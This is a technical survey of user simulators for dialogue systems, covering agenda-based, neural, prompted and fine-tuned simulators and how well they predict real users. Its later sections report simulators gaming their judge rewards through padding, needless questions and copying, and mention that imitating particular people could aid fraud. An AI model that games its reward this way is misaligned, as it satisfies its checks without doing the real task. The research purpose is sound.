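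Schatzmann and Young compared three dialogue policies by having each of 36 people hold two dialogues with each policy. The policy trained on a hand-written agenda simulator averaged 72.2 points, and people believed they had completed the task in 83.3% of its dialogues. For the policy trained on the simulator with learned probabilities, the figures were 83.2 points and 97.2%.

Training on the learned simulator produced better policies than training on the hand-written one, but the learned simulator was less accurate at predicting how policies would score with people. At low error rates, the policies scored about 80 points with people, while the hand-written simulator predicted about 95 and the learned one less than 60. The learned simulator's users were harder to serve than real callers, but they also behaved in more varied ways, which probably made the policy trained with them more robust.

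The third policy trained on the learned simulator with an error channel set to corrupt 25% of acts. Simulated tests predicted that this would help, but with people, the policy trained without errors did better on most measures. The error rate was realistic, since the system misunderstood 28.3% of people's turns. But the policy had trained for errors that did much more damage in simulated conversations than in real ones, where people largely coped with them.

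Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, wanted to train a policy for a product that didn't exist yet, a music player for cars that could read out search results or show them on a screen. They had six hidden human operators play the system for 21 people in a driving simulator. The recordings were too few for a bigram table, because 25% of the pairs of system and user acts never occurred. Rieser and Lemon therefore built two user simulators. The one for training grouped similar system acts and pooled users' reactions to them, which made its behavior more exploratory. The one for testing stayed closer to the recorded frequencies but gave every missing pair a small probability.

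They also estimated the reward from questionnaires instead of choosing it. A regression on the users' ratings of how easy the task was gave

reward = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The presentation score peaked at about 15 items on the screen and was negative for four or more items read aloud. The regression explained only 14% of the variation in the ratings, so its weights are rough estimates.

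The learned policy was compared with a strategy that imitated the average operator. Seventeen people held 204 typed dialogues with the two systems. They rated the learned policy about 10% higher on average, and it showed them 9 items at a time instead of 52. Its average reward was 37.6 with people and 44.1 in simulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The operator strategy scored −628 with people and −1,741 in simulation. The simulator ranked the two correctly but greatly exaggerated the gap, partly because real users gave the most specific information first and so reached short lists sooner. The operator strategy was easy to beat because it had no upper limit on the number of items it displayed. Because people typed, the trial didn't test how either system handled speech errors.

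### Neural simulators

The simulator of Li and colleagues keeps the agenda for deciding what to say and uses a neural network only for wording. If it has a template for the chosen act, it uses that. Otherwise, a network trained on 280 labeled dialogues writes the reply. They combined the two because the dataset was small and the network alone made too many mistakes. A dialogue succeeds if the system answers all the user's questions and books the right tickets before the turn limit. It counts as a failure if no suitable ticket exists, even when the system correctly says so. Li and colleagues found that this rule made little difference when comparing algorithms, but a policy trained with it gets no credit for correctly telling a customer that a movie is sold out.

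Other researchers replaced the rules as well. In 2016, El Asri, He and Suleman treated simulation as a *sequence-to-sequence* problem, in which one neural network reads the dialogue so far and another produces the user's next act. Kreyssig and colleagues extended this to whole sentences. At each turn, their network receives the system's latest act, the requests still open, any details the system has got wrong, and the slots the user cares about. It generates a sentence word by word, drawing words at random so that the same situation can lead to different replies. The sentence contains placeholders for values such as "Thai", which the program fills in afterwards. Because the simulator writes text, a developer can also use it with systems that interpret the user's words directly.

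To train a simulator on recorded calls, Kreyssig and colleagues had to account for callers changing their minds. The labels for each turn listed everything the caller had asked for up to and including that turn. A simulator trained on these labels would learn to say whatever had just been added to its goal, but it gets no such hints when it talks to a new system. They therefore worked out the goal for each turn by going backwards from the end of the dialogue. If a caller asked for Eritrean food in the south, switched to Spanish and finally mentioned a low price, the goal for every turn included "south" and "cheap", but the turns before the switch kept "Eritrean". In use, the simulator changes its goal only when the system reports that it can't find a match.

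Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies on this neural simulator and five on an agenda-based one, using the 20-point reward and a limit of 25 turns. They then ran a cross-simulator test, evaluating each policy on the simulator it hadn't trained with. Policies trained on the neural simulator succeeded in 94.0% of dialogues with the agenda-based simulator, but policies trained on the agenda-based simulator succeeded in only 45.5% of dialogues with the neural one.

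With people, most of this difference disappeared. Paid users held 250 dialogues with each of four policies, two from each simulator, and judged whether each dialogue had succeeded. The success rates were 91.8% and 93.4% for the policies from the neural simulator, and 90.0% and 88.5% for the policies from the agenda-based simulator. Pooling each pair gives a difference of 3.4 points with a standard error of about 1.8, so it could be due to chance. The cross-simulator test probably identified the better simulator for training, but it greatly underestimated the agenda-trained policies, one of which succeeded in 71.5% of dialogues with the neural user and 90.0% with people.

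### Six simulators and six policies

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, made the broadest comparison of this period. They built six simulators for restaurant search from the same collection of dialogues. Three chose their acts with an agenda, and three learned their behavior from the dialogues. The simulators' wording came from templates, sentences written by real users, or a neural network. Shi and colleagues trained one policy on each simulator and had 100 paid users try each policy and say whether it had solved their problem, with "partially" counting as half. Ten volunteers also read simulated dialogues and rated the simulators.

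| Simulator used for training | Readers' rating of the simulator | Policy's success with that simulator | Policy's average success with all six simulators | Problem solved, according to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, real users' sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, neural wording | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
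| Learned, real users' sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, fully neural | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

A policy's success with its own simulator was almost no guide to its success with people. The rank correlation between the two was 0.14, compared with 0.83 when success was averaged over all six simulators. These correlations are imprecise, because there were only six policies and the users' answers had margins of error of 5 to 7 points, but the difference is large. Even the average was a poor estimate of the actual success rate. For the policy trained on the learned simulator with real users' sentences, the average was 57.3%, while the success rate reported by people was 82.3%.

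The readers' ratings were no better as a guide to training. Readers liked the learned simulator with templates best, but the policy trained on it came second to last when tested with people. Dialogues that read well can still leave out situations that a system has to handle, and Shi and colleagues traced the learned simulators' weakness to such gaps. The agenda-based simulator had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer, whereas the learned simulators mostly followed the main paths in the recorded dialogues. The policies trained on the learned simulators therefore had less practice with that question, which real users did ask.

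The simulated user's wording also affected success rates. The policy trained with templates and an agenda succeeded in 97.5% of dialogues with its own simulator, but in only 54.0% when the same agenda used real users' sentences. The policy trained on real sentences succeeded in 96.0% of dialogues with the template user.

Variety in the simulated users' behaviour can explain why learned simulators trained better policies than hand-written ones in some trials but not in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Schatzmann and Young's learned probabilities made an agenda-based user less predictable, and Kreyssig and colleagues drew each word at random. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the rules added variety by leading users into less common situations.

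### What current simulators kept

Hidden user goals, limits on conversation length, and automatic outcome checks, such as τ-bench's, are still standard. Some benchmarks still use rules to choose the user's next reaction and a language model to write the words. Cross-simulator tests have become more useful now that more simulators are available. The error channel is relevant mainly to voice systems, since an assistant that receives typed text has no speech recognizer.

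An agenda-based simulator keeps a constraint that the user hasn't mentioned on a stack until the user states it or the goal changes, and *n* controls how much comes off the stack at once. Most simulators built on language models have no stack. The model has the whole goal in its instructions, and at every turn it has to work out from the transcript what it has already said and how much to reveal next.

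## Prompting a language model to play the user

A role-playing simulator is a general language model with written instructions to act as a user. The instructions have to cover the user's role, its goal, the facts it knows, when to reveal them, how it writes and when it stops. A prompt for the airline customer could look like this:

| Part | Instruction to the model | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
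| Role | You are a customer writing to an airline's chat assistant. Write only the customer's messages, and never mention these instructions. | Offering help, or writing both sides of the conversation |
| Hidden goal | You want to move your Madrid flight from Friday to Sunday for a fee of €60 or less. If that's impossible, keep the Friday flight. | Accepting the €85 offer, or haggling forever over something the airline can't provide |
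| Known facts | Your name is Ana Ruiz and your booking reference is K7M2QD. You don't know the airline's fare rules. If the assistant asks for anything else, say you don't have it. | Inventing a card number, or arguing like an expert on fares |
| When to reveal them | Start by saying only that you need to change a flight. Give other details when asked. Mention your €60 limit only if the assistant asks about it or quotes a higher fee. | Telling everything in the first message |
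| Persona | You're on your phone between meetings. Write short messages without capitals, such as "sunday evening is ok, how much". | Long, polished messages |
| Stopping signal | Once the assistant confirms the change, or tells you it can't be done for €60, reply with only the word DONE. You can send at most 10 messages. | Leaving before the answer arrives, or exchanging thanks until the limit |

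The first four parts determine what the user says, and the persona determines how the user says it. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the task and the persona in separate blocks, so a developer can change the persona without changing the task.

The program running the conversation ends it as soon as the simulator writes the stop word, even if the same message asks a question. The prompt in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore forbids the stop word in any message that contains a question or request. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lets the simulator end the conversation only after the fourth turn. This prevents early exits but also rules out users who get what they need from one answer.

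### Choices outside the prompt text

The simulator can write the opening message, or the developer can copy one from a real conversation, as Suh and colleagues did in some of their simulators. A copied opening has a real person's wording and omissions, but the model still writes the user's later messages. A new product without logs has no real openings to copy.

The persona should suit the task. *PersonaForge* (2026) builds each user around a real request, because people with different jobs and technical skills ask for the same thing differently. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), the instructions for writing personas require a reason when a user is distracted and warn against users who summarize the assistant's points or say "I understand."

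*Temperature* controls how random the model's word choices are. At 1, the model draws each word with its assigned probability, and at 0 it always picks the most probable word. Suppose the first word of a reply determines whether a customer accepts a €55 fee, and the model gives refusal a probability of 30%. The customer refuses in 30% of conversations at a temperature of 1, in 23% at 0.7, and never at 0. A low temperature makes a test easier to repeat but makes less common reactions rarer or removes them.

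The choice of model can matter more than any of these settings. Zhu and colleagues had six models play the customer in τ-bench without personas or instructions about behavior. GPT-4o's messages averaged 122 characters, while GPT-5-mini's averaged 494. The same customer-service agent completed 77.2% of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, but 50.9% with GPT-5-mini.

Developers also have to decide how to label the conversation history. Chat models receive it as messages marked "user" or "assistant", and they are trained to write the ones marked "assistant". *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reports that GPT models stayed in the user's role better when the labels were swapped, so that the simulator's own earlier messages were marked "assistant".

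### Losing the goal

A simulator can lose track of its goal even when the prompt states it clearly. In one example from Mehri and colleagues, a simulated shopper accepts a refund in store credit, against its goal. Mehri and colleagues read roughly 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, played the user, and sorted the failures into five types. The percentages are shares of the failures, not of the conversations.

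| Failure | Share | What it looks like in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | The user should return one item and exchange another, but asks to return both |
| Contradiction | 23% | The user has no card details, but makes some up when the assistant asks |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | The user leaves before getting an answer, or keeps talking until the limit |
| Poor length management | 12% | The user runs out of turns with flights still to book |
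| Misprioritization | 11% | The user keeps pressing an impossible request, or leaves after the first of several tasks |

Mehri and colleagues measure such failures automatically by keeping a *goal state* outside the simulator. One language model splits the goal into components, and another updates each component's status after every turn. A task starts as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. It is "attempted" if the simulated user did its part but the assistant or the booking system failed. Preferences count as misaligned until the user expresses them. Facts about the user and rules of conduct, such as revealing little personal information, start as aligned and become permanently misaligned the first time the user contradicts or breaks them.

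Five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had average success rates of 61% to 91% across the different kinds of component, depending on the model and benchmark. They pursued or completed at least 78% of their tasks but kept only 18% to 66% of their rules of conduct. The rate for rules is low partly because one breach counts as failure for the whole conversation.

Showing the model the goal state before every reply can also help the simulator, much as an agenda tracks what is left to say. This raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 points, but on one benchmark it lowered Gemma-3-27B's from 83.0% to 73.9%. Repeating the original goal before each reply worked better than showing the full goal state in 5 of 15 comparisons. It is worth trying first, since the tracker has to check every component after every turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues needed only one extra prompt to update the user's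 state turn by turn.

### Losing the persona

A simulated user can pursue the right goal and still stop behaving like the person it is meant to play. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns with a therapist. The paper defines three measures of consistency, all based on a judge model J(x, y) that returns 1 if *y* is consistent with *x* and 0 if it isn't. Let P be the persona prompt and r₁, …, r_T the simulated user's lines.

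- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the average of J(P, r_t), or the share of lines that fit the persona.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the average, from the second line on, of the minimum of J(r_i, r_t) over all earlier lines r_i. A line scores 0 if it contradicts even one of them.
- *Q&A consistency* uses multiple-choice questions about the persona. The simulator answers them again after each turn, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

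One persona, Ethan, was born and raised in Wisconsin, but the simulator introduced him in conversation as coming from the Pacific Northwest. If Ethan never mentions Wisconsin afterwards, his line-to-line consistency is perfect, so only the other two measures can detect the error. Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern in open-ended conversation, scoring 0.99 on line-to-line consistency and 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency.

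Abdulhai and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Their headline result is that inconsistency fell by over 55%, but the detailed results give the increase in prompt-to-line consistency, which was 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. These are different quantities, since a rise in consistency from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, is a 50% increase in consistency but a 75% reduction in inconsistency.

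The main test used the same measure as the training, so it is weak evidence that the simulated users became more realistic. People change their minds, but a patient who never responds to good therapy would score perfectly on it. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes.

### Saying too much and agreeing too easily

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations held by 146 people with 1,856 held by simulated users. Both groups asked an assistant for help with planning trips, recipes or gifts, or with learning a new skill.

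| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Conversations with a promise to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Conversations with a polite tone | 5% | 99.8% |

People mostly wrote in a neutral tone and gave no feedback. But people and simulated users explored their plans in a similar order, usually covering many aspects before going into detail. All the simulated users were GPT models, so other models might differ less from people, or differ in other ways.

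The excess information often appears in the first message. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* gives the example of a simulated customer who opens with a full name, email address, order number and order date. A real customer would typically just give a first name, such as Sarah, and ask for help with a return.

It is easier to spot a simulated user slipping into the assistant's role. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has its judge model penalize simulated users who ask "How can I help?" *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that even UserLM-8b, a model trained to write users' messages, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

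Older simulators tended to accept whatever the assistant told them, but some newer ones object too often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real chats in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's opinion, and had models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

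The GPT-6 Luna simulator's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, the simulator objected 16% of the time if a judge model considered the claim correct and 58% of the time if not. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one chat, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

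Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but pushed back at least twice as often. Language models assigned all the labels in this study, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Telling the GPT-6 Luna simulator to use only knowledge that the user had shown reduced how often it pushed back when the assistant endorsed an incorrect claim, from 57% to 41%. The instruction had almost no effect when the assistant wrongly challenged the user. The line about fare rules in the airline prompt may therefore work only some of the time. Google Research's *ConvApparel* also lists encyclopedic knowledge and unusual patience as faults of simulated shoppers.

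### The likely cause

*Flipping the Dialogue* traces the problem to the training that turns a language model into an assistant. This training rewards complete, well-organized answers without ambiguity or grammatical errors. People phrase their requests less carefully and refine them as they go, so a model prompted to play the user has to behave in ways that its training discouraged.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues looked for this conflict inside Qwen 3.5 9B in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026). They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted its average internal activations for the assistant's perspective from those for the user's, which gave a direction that represents the user's role. Pushing the activations in this direction made the model's requests shorter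 and more casual, and pushing in the opposite direction made the requests longer and more formal.

Most of the 20 assistant traits tested, such as cooperativeness, pointed away from the user direction, although the effect was modest. The simulator's activations also moved away from the user direction as conversations got longer, which would explain why a simulator can start well and later sound like an assistant. These results support the explanation in *Flipping the Dialogue*, but only a comparison with the same model before assistant training could show that the training created the conflict.

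Steering the model more strongly in the user direction doesn't solve the problem. When the model played a struggling math student, strong steering raised the share of messages expressing doubt from 39% to 57%, further above the 34% for real students. It also made individual user profiles harder to tell apart.

### Directive amplification

Written instructions can cause the same kind of exaggeration, which Zhu and colleagues call *directive amplification*. Some τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer how to behave, for example "You are extremely distraught." Given this instruction, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Across the benchmark, such directives raised the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustrated words from 2.1% to 16.7%. GPT-4o's rate rose only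 from 0.9% to 1.2%. Because the same task produces different customers depending on the model, scores from different simulators are hard to compare.

Removing the directives raised the agent's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, and the rate rose with all six simulator models. The average on airline tasks barely changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directives made the retail tasks artificially difficult. The results show that the directives made those tasks harder, but not that the difficulty was artificial, since real customers can be distraught and no people did the tasks for comparison.

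Much milder instructions can also change the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, adding an instruction to use polite words sparingly moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category and lowered the success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%. Some of this may be chance, because Zhu and colleagues got success rates of 42% and 50% from two runs of the same airline test with GPT-4o as the customer.

Zhu and colleagues give the simulator profiles made up of commands, rather than adjectives, with examples from a real person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, followed by messages in which the person did so. The examples show how far to take each habit. The researchers extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat and had a judge model compare simulated conversations with the real ones. Adding profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Both figures include technical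 knowledge, which matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions (personality, language, information sharing and pacing), the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

A profile can also interfere with the goal. In one airline task, the customer was supposed to cancel two reservations and leave the other passengers' bookings alone. A simulator with a terse persona left out these details, and the agent canceled four. In another task, a hesitant customer who was supposed to insist on a refund agreed to a cancellation at the first offer. Zhu and colleagues assigned the profiles to tasks at random, so some of these conflicts may come from personas that didn't suit the task. Language was the hardest dimension to imitate. Even when explicitly told to keep a person's typos and poor grammar, GPT-4o matched the real user's language in only 26.2% of conversations.

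## Training a language model to behave like real users

A prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, along with the assistant habits it learned in training. A fine-tuned simulator learns from what users wrote.

### Predicting the user's turns

*Flipping the Dialogue* trains a model to write the user's side of WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. A conversation with K user turns gives K + 1 training examples. The model learns to output a user turn in each of the first K, and a marker that ends the conversation in the last, which follows the final assistant reply.

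WildChat doesn't record what its users wanted, so GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the user's aim in each conversation, called the *intent*. A developer needs the intent to direct the simulator to a particular task. The intents give only the general aim, such as changing a flight, because the simulator mostly copies out an intent that is fully detailed.

Let *I* be the intent, and let *h*, *a* and *u* again stand for the history, the assistant's reply and the user's next turn. Training minimizes

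L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(u | I, h, a)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over all user turns in the logs. Only the user's tokens and the end marker count towards this loss. The model reads the intent and the assistant's replies, but isn't trained to write them.

If a customer's reply has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the whole reply has a probability of 0.02 and adds −log 0.02, or 3.9, to the loss. Researchers often report *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is 3.7 here. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns higher probabilities, on average, to real users' words.

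The logs need a lot of cleaning. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) started with a million WildChat conversations. Removing toxic ones left 529,428, keeping only those in English left 284,168, and deleting repeated prompts left 135,901.

The intents can also introduce the same look-ahead error as labels taken from complete conversations, since GPT-4o may have included something the user wanted only because of the assistant's replies. Keeping the intents general reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

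### UserLM and prompted assistants

The main model in *Flipping the Dialogue*, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 343,951 conversations. The table compares it with two prompted assistants.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends conversations where real users did (F1 score, maximum 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Doesn't answer its own question when the assistant asks it to | 80.2% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
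| Keeps to its request when the assistant suggests something else | 88.7% | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| Detector's average confidence that a person wrote the text (90.2% for real users) | 0.04% | 3.3% | 80.2% |

GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on the first three tests, although GPT-4o is the better assistant. Fine-tuning Llama base models, which had only learned to continue text, gave lower perplexities than fine-tuning versions that were already assistants. The larger base model also did better than the smaller one, whereas among the assistant versions the 8-billion-parameter model ended with a perplexity of 27.3 and the 1-billion-parameter model with 18.5.

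The claim in the paper's summary that "better assistants yield worse simulators" is stronger than the evidence. The comparison covers two pairs of models, and GPT-4o, the better assistant, wrote more varied opening messages than GPT-4o-mini. The results show only that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulator.

In another experiment, simulated users asked a GPT-4o assistant to complete 65 math and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. *Flipping the Dialogue* presents the lower score as more realistic, but the experiment included no human users for comparison. UserLM-8b left out more of the required information than GPT-4o did and added far more demands that weren't in the tasks, such as a name for a function or a ban on built-in commands. These omissions and additions may explain some of the drop.

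### Learning the reasons behind a reply

Fine-tuning on users' replies trains a model to predict the exact words a user chose, but the same user could have expressed the same opinion differently. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who disagrees with a plan and might either call it a bad idea or sarcastically praise its promising start. They found that models fine-tuned this way picked up the users' tone but often took the opposite side.

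HumanLM is trained to describe the user's state of mind as well as to write the user's reply. The description covers six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and way of communicating. At each training step, the program picks one dimension and the model writes several descriptions for it, such as "disagrees with the policy". A judge model, given the real reply, compares the descriptions and scores each from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring descriptions more probable. The model also writes complete replies, which the judge scores in the same way. The separate scores give the model more to learn from, because a single score for a reply doesn't show whether the stance or the emotion was wrong.

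Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six collections of replies, from book reviews to emails. It scored 13.2 out of 100 on average for matching the content of real replies, while the best alternative scored 10.4. The relative improvement was 36% for book reviews but only 4.3% for chats with assistants. In a separate test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and compared three simulated answers with their own. HumanLM's answer was closest in 41.4% of cases, and the other two models' answers were closest in 30.6% and 27.9%. The evidence is therefore stronger for predicting opinions than for simulating someone using an assistant.

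*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers in business conversations where the agent speaks first and may try to talk the customer into something. The simulator has a fixed profile and a changing record of the customer's concerns, trust, emotion, patience and willingness to take part. Before each reply, it writes out its reasoning about the agent's goal, which concerns matter most, what to do next, how its state has changed and what tone to use. The fine-tuning loss covers both the reasoning and the reply.

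Reinforcement learning then trains the simulator. One reward depends on whether the output has the required format, which a program checks. Others depend on whether the reply fits the profile and carries out the plan, whether the reasoning is sound, and how well the simulator recognizes and counters manipulation.

Zhang and colleagues tested simulated customers on 220 cases with 11 manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. On their measure of robustness, where lower is better, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.4 when it replied directly and 31.4 when it reasoned first. Training reduced the score with reasoning to 14.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from reasoning before replying. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scored 4.1 without any training as a user. The test counts resisting manipulation as good behavior, although real customers sometimes give in to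 false urgency, and there are no human scores for comparison.

Ordinary chat logs don't contain the users' thoughts. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro guess them, along with a rating of the assistant, for 238,636 points in WildChat conversations. Training on these guesses reduced the perplexity of a 27-billion-parameter simulator from 3.30 to 3.11. But the simulator became worse at criticizing the assistant when real users had done so. Its F1 score fell from 73.8 to 69.9, mainly because it missed more of these occasions.

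### Rewarding replies that pass for human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, don't require the simulator to match what the user said. Their method, Turing-RL, rewards any reply that the user could plausibly have written. A judge model reads the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the simulated one seems to be). The reward is

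r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

If the judge can't tell the replies apart, *s* is 4 and the reward is 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. They also penalize replies whose length differs too much from that of the real one.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. The table shows how often these people picked the simulated reply instead.

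| Training | Chats with assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%. On Reddit, Turing-RL raised the score to 50%, but so did the reward for similar content. In chats, fine-tuning alone had already reached 50%, and Turing-RL exceeded it, with a confidence interval of 52% to 62%. By the reasoning behind the cap, Turing-RL may be exaggerating features people associate with human writing. The test covered only single replies, so a simulator could pass it and still reveal its goal too early or never lose patience. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate a particular person's messages could be used for fraud.

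### The three training stages of MIMESIS

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, combine imitation, reasoning and rewards. The larger of their two simulators has 9 billion parameters.

The first stage applies the basic recipe to 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. The model learned to write users' messages but largely lost its ability to reason. On the MISTAKES test, its accuracy fell from 60.7 to 25.7, and the median length of its reasoning fell from 540 words to 56. Reinforcement learning directly after this stage raised accuracy only to 36.0 and cut the median length of reasoning to one word. The training examples went straight from the conversation to the user's message, so the model had learned to write the message without reasoning first.

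The second stage uses ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. Unlike Gemini's notes, these thoughts come from the users themselves, although people can be wrong about their own reasons. The simulator learns to write such thoughts privately before its public message. With this stage, the finished simulator scored 63.0 on the same test and wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning.

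The third stage is reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once. Twenty-three come from an existing collection that includes conversation, role play and predicting people's judgments. The other task trains 13 behaviors that GPT-5.6 identified in ThoughtTrace. The table illustrates each behavior with the airline customer.

| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Rejects a flight for landing after dinner, having never mentioned a time |
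| Shifting requirements | Asks for a window seat, then a free bag, once a flight has been found |
| Not answering questions | Replies "just change it" when asked for the new date |
| Persisting with the impossible | Keeps asking for a free change after hearing that the fare doesn't allow it |
| Blaming the assistant for missing details | Gives no date, then complains that the assistant chose the wrong one |
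| Switching aims | Drops the change halfway through and asks about lost luggage |
| Stacking constraints | Rules out each flight on offer with a new restriction |
| False premise | Insists that a colleague already promised a refund |
| Vague pressure | Writes "no, wrong, hurry up" |
| Abandoning the conversation | Leaves before choosing a flight |
| Self-contradiction | Is traveling alone, then needs two seats |
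| Overloading | Requests a new flight, a refund, a meal and a receipt in one message |
| Belittling | Writes "even you should manage this" |

Hidden criteria made up 40.7% of the instances in ThoughtTrace and shifting requirements 13.4%. Training takes place in customer-support scenarios with fixed records and policies, so a customer can only withhold information it has. A third of the examples call for no special behavior, so that the simulator doesn't become difficult all the time. A judge model scores whether the behavior occurs (*e*), whether it comes at a suitable point (*p*), how natural the conversation is (*n*), and whether it is consistent with the scenario (*c*). The reward is

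r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The program halves this reward if the simulator announces the behavior instead of acting it out. At first, 41% of the larger model's conversations contained announcements such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but these largely disappeared within 50 training steps.

The reward gives more weight to behavior than to accuracy. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and a simulator that scores 0 on consistency and 1 on everything else still gets a reward of 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the simulator stays consistent with the facts of the scenario, though consistency hardly changed during training in their tests. Including the behavior task raised similarity to human customers on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2 out of 100. Agents trained against MIMESIS also performed better with unfamiliar simulators than agents trained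 against GPT-5.5. In another test, a judge model could still distinguish MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

### How simulators game their rewards

The cap in Turing-RL and the penalty in MIMESIS both address the risk that a simulator, like an assistant, can exploit flaws in its reward during training. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) measured how severe this exploitation can become. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations. A judge of the same size rewarded lines that meant the same as the real one and contained all its information.

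The judge's scores rose steadily while the simulator got worse. The model's average log-probability for the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 for the version that reasoned before answering. When two people compared 100 of the simulator's lines with the real ones, neither trained version won any comparisons, while the untrained model had won 36.5%.

Gandhi and colleagues list the tricks it learned:

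- writing extremely long replies
- repeating details of the conversation to confirm them
- asking needless questions
- offering several alternative replies in parentheses
- copying recent lines word for word

Most of these tricks exploit the reward for completeness, because a reply that says a bit of everything is likely to include what the real person said. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some tricks, but the model learned others. A stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to exploit but too expensive to use for training.

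Their alternative doesn't score the model's replies at all. The model writes a thought *z* about the conversation *x*, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the real reply *y*. The probability of the real reply is an average over possible thoughts, and since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

log p(y | x) = log E_z[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(y | x, z)]

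Training raises the right-hand side, which is the average log probability of the real reply. Suppose two thoughts are equally likely and give the real reply probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The left side is the log of the average probability, which is log 0.25, or −1.39, and the right side is −1.61. Training can raise the right side by making the first thought more likely or by making the real reply more probable after either thought. It does not reward long, evasive replies.

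This method reached a log-probability of −1.24, compared with −1.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. It won 49.75% of the human comparisons and fine-tuning won 47.25%, but with 100 examples that difference is too small to show which is better.

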